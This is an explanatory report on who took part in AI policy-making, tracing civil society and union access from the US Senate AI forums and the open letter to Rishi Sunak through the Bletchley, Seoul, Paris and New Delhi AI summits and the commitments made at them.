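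Schumer told reporters after the first forum that later ones could be open to the public, but none was. The hosts partly met the objections by inviting a wider range of guests and publishing written statements from most guests at the later forums. The wider range pleased Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum and told Miller that she had been unhappy with the balance of the first. Schumer's office released the statements from the second forum as *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The working group's list of guests links to no statements from the first.

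The statements are a useful record of what each guest asked for, but they leave out the senators' questions and the guests' replies to one another. That conversation was supposed to be the advantage of meeting in private.

### The roadmap and the shadow report

On 15 May 2024 the four hosts published a 31-page "roadmap" of recommendations for the Senate's committees, which they often asked only to "consider" or "explore" a subject. Young said the group had embraced vagueness where necessary to reach agreement, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One of the most definite recommendations was that the government should spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, as soon as possible.

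Five days later a coalition of campaign groups published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It made demands under eleven headings, from racial justice to climate change, and linked to 206 sources. The groups called detailed analysis of the roadmap "futile" because they thought a process built around industry could only have produced a text that suited industry. They accepted that unions, academics and civil society had attended the forums, but argued that the conversation had marginalised them.

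The guest lists help to explain the anger. Of the thirteen groups that contributed to the shadow report, only one, the racial justice group Color Of Change, had a representative at any of the forums. The AI Now Institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had none. Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had attended the sixth forum, was milder, calling the roadmap "an important step forward" that left key questions open. It also supported many of the shadow report's goals. But some other guests criticised the roadmap too, according to Tech Policy Press.

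Parts of the shadow report's case are weaker than its tone suggests. It complained that 41% of the forums' participants had ties to the technology industry, so most did not. It also said that the senators had left AI's environmental effects out of the conversation entirely, but the roadmap asks for data on data centres' energy use and for action on AI's rising energy demand. However, no environmental group was on the guest lists, and the roadmap treats energy mainly as a matter of cost and of competition with China.

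The better test is to trace particular requests into the text. On money, the shadow report presents the $32 billion as the product of an industry-driven process, and Kak and Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, were also concerned about the proposal. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that Schmidt had chaired, and Schumer said that a guest had raised it at the first forum. But the working group reported that everyone at the second forum supported spending at least as much as the commission had recommended. Those guests included the president of the civil rights group NAACP, an AFL-CIO official and Alexandra Reeve Givens. This is the hosts' summary, and there is no public transcript to check it against.

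The two documents are close on **privacy**. The shadow report calls on Congress to legislate for data minimisation, meaning that companies may collect only the personal data they need. The roadmap supports "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and lists data minimisation among the issues it should address. Civil society guests, including Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, had asked for such a law at the sixth forum. His written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), also called for public investment in technologies that protect privacy, and the roadmap suggests incentives for research on them. He had less success with his request that the law encourage open AI models, since the roadmap only calls for committees to study the differences between open and closed ones.

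Surman's attendance was probably not decisive on privacy. A House committee had approved a privacy bill by a large bipartisan majority in 2022, and most guests at the sixth forum already agreed that AI legislation needed privacy rules.

Workers are a harder test, because their unions wanted things many employers oppose. Five union representatives attended the third forum. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United called for a legal right to bargain over AI at work and a requirement that employers show their systems are safe. Claude Cummings of the Communications Workers of America wanted a ban on abusive surveillance and a right to appeal to a human against a machine's decision. The shadow report similarly calls for workers to be in "a decision-making position on AI".

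The unions had asked for power over decisions. The roadmap instead encourages efforts to ensure that they, along with employers, developers and civil society, "are consulted" as companies develop and deploy AI. It does not mention bargaining, and it contains no ban on workplace surveillance. The choice of guests may not be the reason, since unions outnumbered companies at the workforce forum. Young had told an interviewer in November that he expected labour to be one of the most divisive subjects, and the roadmap needed the agreement of two Republicans.

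## The open letter to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit

In Washington, most critics of the July commitments spoke up after the companies had signed, but in Britain many complained before the AI Safety Summit began. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, three organisations released an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The best known was the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members. The others were Connected by Data, which wants communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

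### Who signed it

The organisers announced more than 100 signatories. The release from the TUC describes them in one place as organisations, experts and campaigners, and in another as civil society organisations. The first description is the accurate one, because some people signed as individuals. The signatories included:

- unions and their federations, from Unite and the National Union of Journalists in Britain to the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers;
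- human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International;
- other campaign and consumer groups, such as Consumers International;
- technology organisations such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, and individuals linked to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI;
- academics and, according to the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, members of the House of Lords.

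Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the signatories represented the interests of millions of people. The claim is easier to defend for the unions, whose members elect their leaders, than for campaign groups whose supporters have no vote. The unions' membership figures also overlap, since the TUC and the AFL-CIO both belong to the International Trade Union Confederation.

Two signatories had advised the government on AI. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation until the government quietly disbanded the board that September, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

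### Two complaints and one request

The letter, about 300 words long, criticises the summit for marginalising the workers and communities most affected by AI, and for dwelling on speculative catastrophes while algorithms were already harming people. Marsh reported in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the choice of subject by saying that nobody had yet done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier".

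The complaints are independent. The government could have invited union leaders to a summit on human extinction, or only employers and software firms to one on workplace surveillance.

On the first complaint, the signatories' only request was that a wide range of expertise, and the voices of the communities most exposed to harm, "have a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not name anyone who should attend, say how many places they wanted or ask to see the draft declaration. It is unclear whether "equal" meant equal to the companies or to the governments.

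The vagueness probably made it easier for so many different groups to sign, but it also made the request easy to deflect, since a government can point to somebody it has listened to. The letter also came late. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, so diplomats must have nearly finished the text by then, and the signatories had a better chance of influencing what came later.

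The TUC had a more definite proposal, which a government could have accepted or refused, but the letter didn't include it. The day after the letter appeared, the TUC's policy officer Mary Towers told a London audience that collective agreements with employers were "the ideal vehicle for the co-governance of AI at work", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. She wanted such agreements to cover the collection of workers' data and the right to have a human review a decision.

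### Critics with invitations

Mozilla and the AI Now Institute both signed the protest letter, even though both appear on the UK Government's list of confirmed attendees.

Timing may be part of the explanation. The UK government added the list to its website only on 31 October, according to its *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023). David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International wrote in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* that a few chosen members of civil society had received "last minute invites". A group could have signed the letter before it knew it was going.

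The signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited" rather than claiming that the government had invited nobody from it, so a group with an invitation could honestly sign the letter. Burke was less careful in the accompanying press release, where she said that the government had "excluded" critical experts and activists.

"Selective" was a fair description, since the academic and civil society part of the list consists mainly of universities, research institutes and think tanks, with no trade union and none of the large human rights organisations that had signed the letter. The government seems to have chosen people for what they knew about AI rather than for whom they represented. It more or less conceded "limited" by promising a "small, but focused group".

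Two critics, Nolan and Maryam, went further than the list supports when they wrote that no human rights groups attended and that civil society there consisted mostly of British think tanks and academics. Most of the organisations in the civil society part of the list were based outside Britain, and they included the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, had predicted in Hüsch's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views, that civil society would have no seat. Some civil society groups did get seats, but the unions did not. Hare also pointed out that labour and rights groups had attended the first of Schumer's forums in the US Senate. Three union presidents had met the heads of the leading labs there seven weeks before Bletchley, so it was possible to include unions in such an event.

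On the first day of the summit, twelve participants (seven organisations and five individual researchers) criticised the guest list in a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). This is probably the protest that Scientific American attributed to eleven organisations. They warned that the government had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, and that their own views could not stand in for those of the communities affected. The statement, also published as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, is much more specific than the open letter. It calls for laws requiring independent tests of AI systems, legal liability when things go wrong, powers for regulators to punish companies, and research free of industry influence.

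Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute attended both days of the summit. On the second day, she warned ministers and AI executives in person that a few private companies could tighten their hold on the economy and on social institutions (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). The letter's signatories had made much the same argument about corporate power.

Having someone in the room to make the excluded groups' case may not have made up for their absence. Kak could argue about the concentration of power, but she runs a research institute with no members to consult, so she could not say which compromises warehouse workers would accept. The head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with companies and campaign groups among its partners, chaired one of the summit's roundtables and praised the "remarkable civil society contingent". The same account, Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety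 Summit*, also mentions a reminder of "who is not in the room".

Connor Leahy also accused large firms of capturing the summit, although his AI safety company, Conjecture, was invited and he is best known for warning about the extreme dangers that the summit was called to discuss. His case shows that critics could object to the firms' influence without objecting to the summit's subject matter. The companies' agreement to cooperate with governments on testing is evidence against capture in the narrow sense, although it was voluntary.

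### The government's 24 events

The closest thing to an official reply is the UK Government's summary of its meetings before the summit, last updated on 31 October, which does not mention the letter. According to the summary, ministers attended most of the 24 events that officials and their partners organised, and hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations took part. Others asked questions online.

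The government had six partner bodies: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, techUK (a trade association) and Founders Forum (a network of entrepreneurs). They could easily reach scientists, engineers and company founders, but none is a union, a rights group or a consumer group. Venture capital firms and think tanks had their own roundtables.

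Officials said their summary represented neither government policy nor a consensus, and that a view might appear because many participants held it or because one person had offered a valuable insight. Participants did not have to give evidence for their views, and the summary does not name the people who held them.

This makes the document hard to use. For example, it records a warning that complicated rules could lead to regulatory capture in favour of large, often foreign, companies, but a reader cannot tell whether one startup raised this or half the people at a meeting. The summary also reports that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks on the summit's agenda, although officials had not tried to find out whether people at the events shared a position.

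The timing of these events matters more than their number. By 25 September the government had published the summit's scope and its five objectives. According to its own summary, officials then invited contributions because places at the summit were limited. Officials welcomed discussion of AI's wider effects, and participants raised bias, disinformation and jobs. But participants could not easily put those subjects at the centre of a summit whose purpose was already public.

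The government had a case for moving quickly. Computer Weekly reported that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative on AI, thought the organisers had done a remarkable amount in ten weeks. But according to Hüsch's collection, the government had announced the summit in June and then taken months to give a date and a place. If officials had spent part of that time asking unions and rights groups what the summit should discuss, the answers could have shaped its objectives.

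The events could still have influenced the detailed programme, the guest list and later policy. The best evidence of this is the planned work of the new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. In its summary, the government promises that the institute will examine risks raised in the discussions, including bias and disinformation as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the government chose this broad remit in response to its critics, it made a real concession. But it might have planned the remit anyway, and the summary lists no decision that officials changed because of what they heard.

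### The Fringe, the Forum and the People's Panel

While the government prepared for the Bletchley summit, other organisations set up a week of public events around it. The largest was the AI Fringe, a programme of talks and discussions in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November.

The organisers of the AI Fringe called it a complement to the summit, and it was not a protest by the excluded. Its supporters included Google DeepMind, the consultancy Accenture and the law firm Clifford Chance, as well as the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Ten of the 24 partners listed in its later report also had places at Bletchley. The organisers broadened the discussion but did not challenge the government's right to choose who attended the summit.

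The Fringe's report improves on the government's summary by giving academics, civil society and industry separate chapters and by naming the six organisations that contributed to the civil society chapter. Those organisations wrote that the public and civil society were absent from decisions about AI policy. Industry contributors also wanted the government to prioritise public concerns about AI's present effects, while still providing for extreme risks. On that point, civil society and industry were closer than the open letter might suggest.

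The AI and Society Forum, held on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection in London, was closer in spirit to the letter. All three of the letter's organisers had speakers there. The forum was an "unconference", where participants help decide what to discuss.

*What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) describes a session that tested what a different group of people would have put on the summit's agenda. Connected by Data gave participants twelve challenges that a parliamentary committee had identified, including bias, privacy, jobs and existential risk. The organisers had added a few more, and participants added others, complaining that the official list was about things rather than people. Everyone then voted for one theme. The five winners, none of them from the committee's list, were people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth.

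The workshop lasted 45 minutes and its participants had chosen to attend a critical event, so it reveals little about public opinion. But it illustrates how much a discussion depends on who draws up the list of issues. Someone invited to comment on the committee's twelve challenges might have said useful things about privacy without mentioning regulatory capture. The group that chose regulatory capture wanted the government to publish a human rights framework for AI and to put people and the planet ahead of shareholders' profits.

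The People's Panel on AI was a more careful attempt to hear from people with no stake in the industry or in campaigning. About a month before the summit, a Connected by Data staff member circulated a rough proposal, inspired by citizens' juries, for members of the public to review the week's events. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*, twelve people from varied backgrounds met online the week before the summit. The Fringe's report names eleven, so one seems to have dropped out.

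Over four days in London the panel attended sessions of the Fringe at the British Library, questioned experts, tried generative AI tools and deliberated with the help of professional facilitators. On 3 November the members presented seven recommendations:

1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments;
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions;
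3. education about AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities;
4. training for workers, perhaps from a fund to which employers contribute;
5. a continuing national conversation, in which the panel itself would go on meeting;
6. collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs;
7. openness by everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

The last suggestion, the recorder, is the most original. It would keep a tamper-proof record of a system's activity, which would stay private unless investigators needed it after an accident. Companies could protect their trade secrets, and the public could still learn from failures. Negotiators could have used this suggestion, which came from people who had known little about AI on Monday.

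Panel members also asked why Britain was not writing binding rules like those the European Union was preparing. A facilitator reported that several left with fewer fears about AI than they arrived with. Representatives of techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded to the presentation, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023).

These findings warrant caution. Eleven people cannot speak for a country, and they did not agree on everything. The organiser had also helped to write the open letter, so the panel's conclusion that citizens should have more say is unsurprising. But a small organisation arranged the panel in about a month, which weakens the argument that there was no time to involve the public. The government could have done the same in the summer and given the results to the officials setting the objectives.

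### What the letter achieved

The organisers' own tally of the letter's media coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), lists 49 items, including an exclusive in the Financial Times and coverage on the BBC's main evening television news. About 4,600 people visited the letter's website. Anyone following the summit that week was likely to hear that unions and campaigners felt left out, and some insiders sympathised. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that she would like trade unions and other communities to be more involved in future summits.

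An effect on the summit itself is much harder to find. The Bletchley Declaration gives civil society a part in work on AI safety and mentions fairness, bias and privacy, as Fortune (2023) noted. But the declaration came out only two days after the letter, so governments had probably already agreed on those passages.

The evidence from later British policy is mixed. In the foreword to their report, the Fringe's organisers said they were encouraged that the government's response to its AI white paper reflected some of the issues raised that week, including discrimination, privacy and skills. They did not claim to have caused this, and the government had begun consulting on the white paper before the summit. In March 2024 the technology department, Connected by Data and members of the People's Panel took part in a joint conference session on public inclusion, *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024).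 The session gave the panel friendly recognition but no power over policy.

The closest match to the letter's request came from Wales. Connected by Data worked with the Welsh Government and TUC Cymru, the Welsh branch of the TUC, on a policy for involving workers when public bodies buy AI systems, according to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25*. A union helped to develop the text, which the TUC did not get to do at Bletchley. But the policy covers public purchasing and places no duties on the leading labs as developers.

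The request has still not been met internationally. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, published in 2026, asks the hosts of the next summit to include civil society in designing the agenda. In *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, published in the Deccan Herald that year, Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, still called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but judged that no later summit had come closer to winning concrete commitments from governments or bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. She also saw civil society's influence in the chair's summary of the discussions, and credited that influence to the few groups that had attended, not to the letter.

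## Who was in the room at Bletchley and at the later summits

The UK Government named 120 organisations and countries that would attend the Bletchley summit: 46 under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 visiting governments and seven multilateral bodies such as the United Nations. By this count academics and civil society were the largest group, which counts against the criticism that large technology companies dominated the event. But the list included no trade unions, and several of the 46 seem to be misclassified.

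### Recounting the Bletchley list

The 46 academic and civil society entries include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state body that funds research. They also include Cohere for AI, which was the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian company listed separately under industry. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, is civil society only in the loose sense that it is neither a government nor a business. Without these three, the group falls to 43. Industry rises to 41 if Cohere for AI is counted with its parent company.

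The classification of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, is also doubtful. It counted as academia at Bletchley, but the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the list of participants for the next summit six months later, lists it under industry. At Seoul it also signed the promises that companies made. If it is counted as industry in 2023 too, the two sides tie at 42.

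Some entries under industry are also odd. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group known for its open-weight models, and the Omidyar Group combines the philanthropy and business interests of eBay's founder. Moving EleutherAI to civil society and setting the Omidyar Group aside with the other grant-maker gives 43 entries for academia and civil society and 40 for industry. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an organ of the African Union, would fit better among the multilateral bodies, which lowers the 43 to 42. However one sorts the doubtful cases, academics and civil society had about as many entries as industry.

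The make-up of the 46 matters more. Twenty-four are universities, academic institutes or learned societies, including three from Oxford alone. Without the five misplaced entries, the rest are 17 non-profit organisations. Three of these are large policy research institutes (Brookings, Carnegie and RAND), and about six work mainly on catastrophic risks, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety. The other eight include the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Partnership on AI. The claim that these groups were excluded is therefore wrong about academics, half right about civil society and entirely right about unions.

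The industry list also included many companies outside Big Tech. The five leading labs accounted for only six of its 40 entries, with Google and Google DeepMind counted separately. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found 34 technology companies on the list: 18 larger, established firms and 16 startups or "scaleups", meaning young firms that are growing fast. Most of the young firms were older and larger than is typical for such companies. Faculty AI, for example, is a British company founded in 2014. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

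A list of organisations is limited evidence because it gives the same weight to a university that sent one researcher for a day as to a company whose chief executive spent an afternoon with the prime minister. About 150 people attended over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and the two days were very different.

### The first day

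On 1 November the guests held eight round tables, four on risks and four on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The organisers kept the press out, as Computer Weekly noted, but the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each discussion in points that officials reviewed with the chair.

No company executive chaired any of the tables. Ministers or government scientists chaired four, and the other chairs were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

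Schaake's table, which discussed what happens as frontier AI spreads through society, went furthest from the official agenda. It concluded that AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", whereas others at the summit used "existential" only for the end of humanity. The table wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy and liability, and to bring a cross-section of citizens, including young people, onto their advisory boards. At least one of the critics led part of the summit, since Schaake also signed their joint statement, which CDT and others published the same day.

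Participants at other tables reached conclusions that the companies are unlikely to have welcomed. Those discussing the role of scientists said that sellers should still have to prove their systems safe, and warned of the concentration of power already seen with the internet. Those discussing loss of control of AI thought that governments might need to restrict some frontier development, or even pause it. Participants at Donelan's table agreed that companies' safety policies were only a baseline and did not replace regulation.

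One of these points, the claim from Schaake's table, reappears in the *Chair's Summary*, published a day later, as a suggestion that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality". Officials changed "existential" to "urgent" and added "may". Jeni Tennison was probably referring to points like this one when she wrote that civil society's influence was visible in the summary.

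The influence was real, but the government gave up little by granting it, because the summary is a British account of a conversation and binds nobody. The summary also lists bolder ideas that the participants agreed to revisit at later summits, including putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and testing models during training. The first is close to what the civil society statement demanded. The discussions at the tables came too late to affect the Bletchley Declaration.

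### The second day and the agreement on testing

The meeting on 2 November was smaller. The *Chair's Summary* describes it as a gathering of world leaders and their deputies, leading AI developers and representatives of civil society. According to the AI Now Institute, its executive director, Amba Kak, was one of three civil society representatives there. The UK government's second *AI Safety Summit 2023* document (2023) summarises three round tables from that day, all chaired by British ministers, whereas outsiders had chaired sessions the day before.

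This was also the day that produced an agreement with the companies. The text, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names everyone who joined:

- ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union;
- ten company entries (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI).

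China joined the declaration on the first day but is not a party to this agreement. Neither is any civil society group or university, nor are 30 of the 40 industry bodies on the Bletchley guest list.

The parties agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring external testing of models developed in their countries, and planned to build their own capacity for testing and share results where they safely could. The *Chair's Summary* is clearer about what the companies agreed to do, which was to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models.

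Sunak presented the agreement as an end to self-regulation. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," he said of the companies, as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). The civil society statement had used the same metaphor the day before, but it is too common in Britain to show that he borrowed it. Axios also noted that the agreement was not binding.

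Kak spoke to the leaders and executives that day, and the AI Now Institute published her remarks. Her warning about a handful of powerful companies rested on an economic argument. If people assume that larger models are always more capable, they will keep building larger ones, which takes chips, cloud computing and data. Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, she said, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an advantage in the cloud, and the largest technology firms held data that nobody else could get. A safety policy based on the assumption that models will keep getting larger would therefore strengthen the companies it was supposed to restrain.

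She also called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices" in the room and said that people who represent public interests should drive the conversation, rather than people with a direct stake in the result. She hoped the later summits in Korea and France would take place in "a very different room".

Her reaction to the testing agreement is more useful for working out who helped shape it. She welcomed the momentum toward independent testing, but called a voluntary consensus between companies "fragile" until lawmakers put it into regulation. She asked whether the testers would have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent, and what would happen when a test revealed a danger. The agreement leaves these questions open, with no terms for access to a model and no consequence for a model that fails.

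These are the kind of comments a good reader makes on a draft, like Linda Griffin's on the White House commitments. But Kak was responding to promises that she said the prime minister had "just announced". Although she was in the room with the people who had made the deal, she was commenting after it was finished. Someone may have shown her the text earlier, but nothing she said suggests it.

Her worry about fragility soon proved justified. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. A clause on access might not have helped, since a company can break a detailed promise as easily as a vague one if there is no penalty, but it would at least have made the breach easier to see.

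### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes it as a partly virtual "mini summit", held alongside a second conference with mostly the same participants. The official lists for Bletchley and Seoul use the same categories, so they are easy to compare.

| Official category | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
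| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Industry | 40 | 18 |
| Governments | 27, without the host | 20, with both hosts |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Trade unions, in any category | 0 | 0 |

Every group shrank, academia and civil society by four-fifths and industry by about half. Industry went from slightly fewer entries than academia and civil society to twice as many. Of the nine remaining academic and civil society entries, four were universities or research academies. The other five were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humane Intelligence, none of them Korean. Kak's organisation, the AI Now Institute, was not on the list.

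Six South Korean groups complained the day before the Seoul summit opened. They included the progressive lawyers' association Minbyun and a large citizens' organisation, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. In Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they wrote that groups critical of the government's AI policies "were not even invited". They also objected that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or which stakeholders would take part. That is a more basic complaint than any at Bletchley, where the British government had at least published its guest list beforehand.

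The Korean groups wanted a forum where all countries could take part equally, instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries". Inquirer's *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* treated this as their main point, and reported that the programme mixed closed and public sessions. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research group, recorded in *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024) that civil society had "minimal representation". It added that companies had sent lawyers instead of chief executives, so a campaigner who got in had less chance of meeting anyone who could change a company's policy.

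Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the few civil society groups that attended, was also disappointed. He said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the lack of unions and civil society had been a big criticism of Bletchley, and that "it's not necessarily been remedied this time around".

The Seoul summit covered a wider range of subjects than Bletchley, with fewer guests. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which had helped to organise the open letter to Sunak, told Computer Weekly that the main positive of Seoul was its attention to harms that were already known. He pointed to British research grants for studying AI's effects on society as a whole. Campaigners can apparently have some influence on the agenda without attending, perhaps through press coverage.

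The companies made their promises on the first day. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would:

- set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model if they could not reduce its risks enough;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France;
- explain how outsiders, including governments, civil society and the public, take part in assessing risks.

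A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

It is unclear who drafted the commitments. The UK Government announced that they "have been agreed with" the companies, and Computer Weekly wrote that the British and South Korean governments had "secured" them. Both descriptions suggest that officials negotiated the commitments with the firms.

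Part of the text, however, can be traced to the White House commitments of July 2023. The signatories also promised to follow "current industry best practice", and the five practices that Computer Weekly listed, from red-teaming to using AI against the world's greatest challenges, all match promises in those commitments. Within ten months, a text that civil society had apparently never seen in draft had become the standard for firms in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Someone left out of the first drafting may therefore miss several later ones, because negotiators in a hurry start from the last document.

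The signatures also show how little attendance mattered to the drafting. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Inflection AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai as signatories, but neither appears among the official participants. Tencent participated but did not sign. More organisations joined in February 2025, nine months after the summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

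Davies thought there was a deeper problem than attendance. As long as promises are voluntary, he said, companies "have all the leverage" because any of them can leave the talks, and governments might end up with rules largely set by industry. He wanted regulators to enter negotiations already holding the legal power to keep a product off the market. If he was right, more civil society groups in Seoul would have improved the conversation, but they and the governments would still have been bargaining from weakness.

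### Paris, February 2025

Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, told a London meeting after the Seoul summit that France would open up the preparations for its own summit and involve campaign groups, creators and coalitions of smaller countries, the Institute for the Future of Work reported. The preparations would have five tracks, including one on the future of work. This offer was more valuable than extra seats, since a working group that meets months ahead can still influence the outcome. But Verdier did not explain how anyone could join the working groups.

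The summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 was far larger than Bletchley. Brookings puts attendance at over 1,000, while techUK's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) puts it at around 3,000. The figures may cover different events, since much happened outside the main conference. Both are totals for everyone who came, so they can't be compared with the lists for Bletchley and Seoul.

Civil society groups were happier with the Paris summit than with the earlier summits. Griffin, of Mozilla, said the French "did a good job of broadening the tent", and Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped Paris had set "the floor and not the ceiling" for participation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. Griffin also thought people could speak more freely at the fringe events, where they expressed anger about the power of a few companies.

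Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) are less positive in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, which compares access at the four summits. They note that Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government and business, but judge that the groups' impact was "variable" and that access to the main summit was restricted. Tennison, in the Deccan Herald, credited France with "a genuine attempt to garner worldwide inputs" but argued that the wish to attract investment had still driven the agenda.

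The companies' most prominent commitments in Paris were financial. Before the summit President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and AI projects, and European governments and companies together pledged around €200 billion. Unions would not be expected to help draft investment plans. The main safety promises under discussion were those made in Seoul, because the companies had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit.

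Google and Salesforce also became core partners in Current AI, a new foundation for AI in the public interest backed by nine governments and several philanthropic bodies. Outsiders could still hope to influence the foundation, because it would keep making decisions after its launch. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that the challenge would be who sat on its governing board and steering committee. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that somebody still had to define "public interest".

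The French working groups gave outsiders the best opportunity at any of these summits to take part before the event, but they did not lead to a new safety agreement with companies by which to judge their influence. The United States and Britain did not sign even the governments' joint declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and safe.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in the series that did not depend on invitations. Brookings puts the recorded attendance at 600,000 and techUK puts it at "over 300,000". Even the lower figure is 2,000 times the number at Bletchley. Tennison wrote that the organisers had brought in students to boost the numbers. techUK, whose members had a pavilion there, may have been describing the same students when it wrote of an "energised cohort of young people", and it praised a conversation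 "for everyone, not just elites".

*From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) traces how the summits' official theme shifted from the extreme risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to the spread of the technology and its role in economic development. Many countries that had felt like spectators in 2023 welcomed the change.

The organisers created more formal openings for outsiders than any earlier host. Working groups, expert groups and officially recognised events preceded the summit, and civil society ran sessions in the main programme. Hickok and colleagues' organisations held a side event that drew more than 400 people. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that the same project helped some four dozen academics and civil society experts to travel there. This was a practical help, because many groups from poorer countries can't afford to attend such meetings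 even when invited.

But on the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke and heads of state and technology executives attended, the organisers excluded civil society. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They call the result a "participation paradox", in which campaigners get more and more invitations to speak on panels while others still set the agenda and make the decisions.

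Some campaigners thought even the panels were unrepresentative. Amnesty International complained in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights was "woefully absent from the start". Tech Policy Press ran a rough keyword check of the programme before the summit and found that words like "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions. It linked the sparse participation by Indian groups to the shrinking freedom of rights organisations in the country, a problem the summit's organisers could hardly have fixed by admitting more people.

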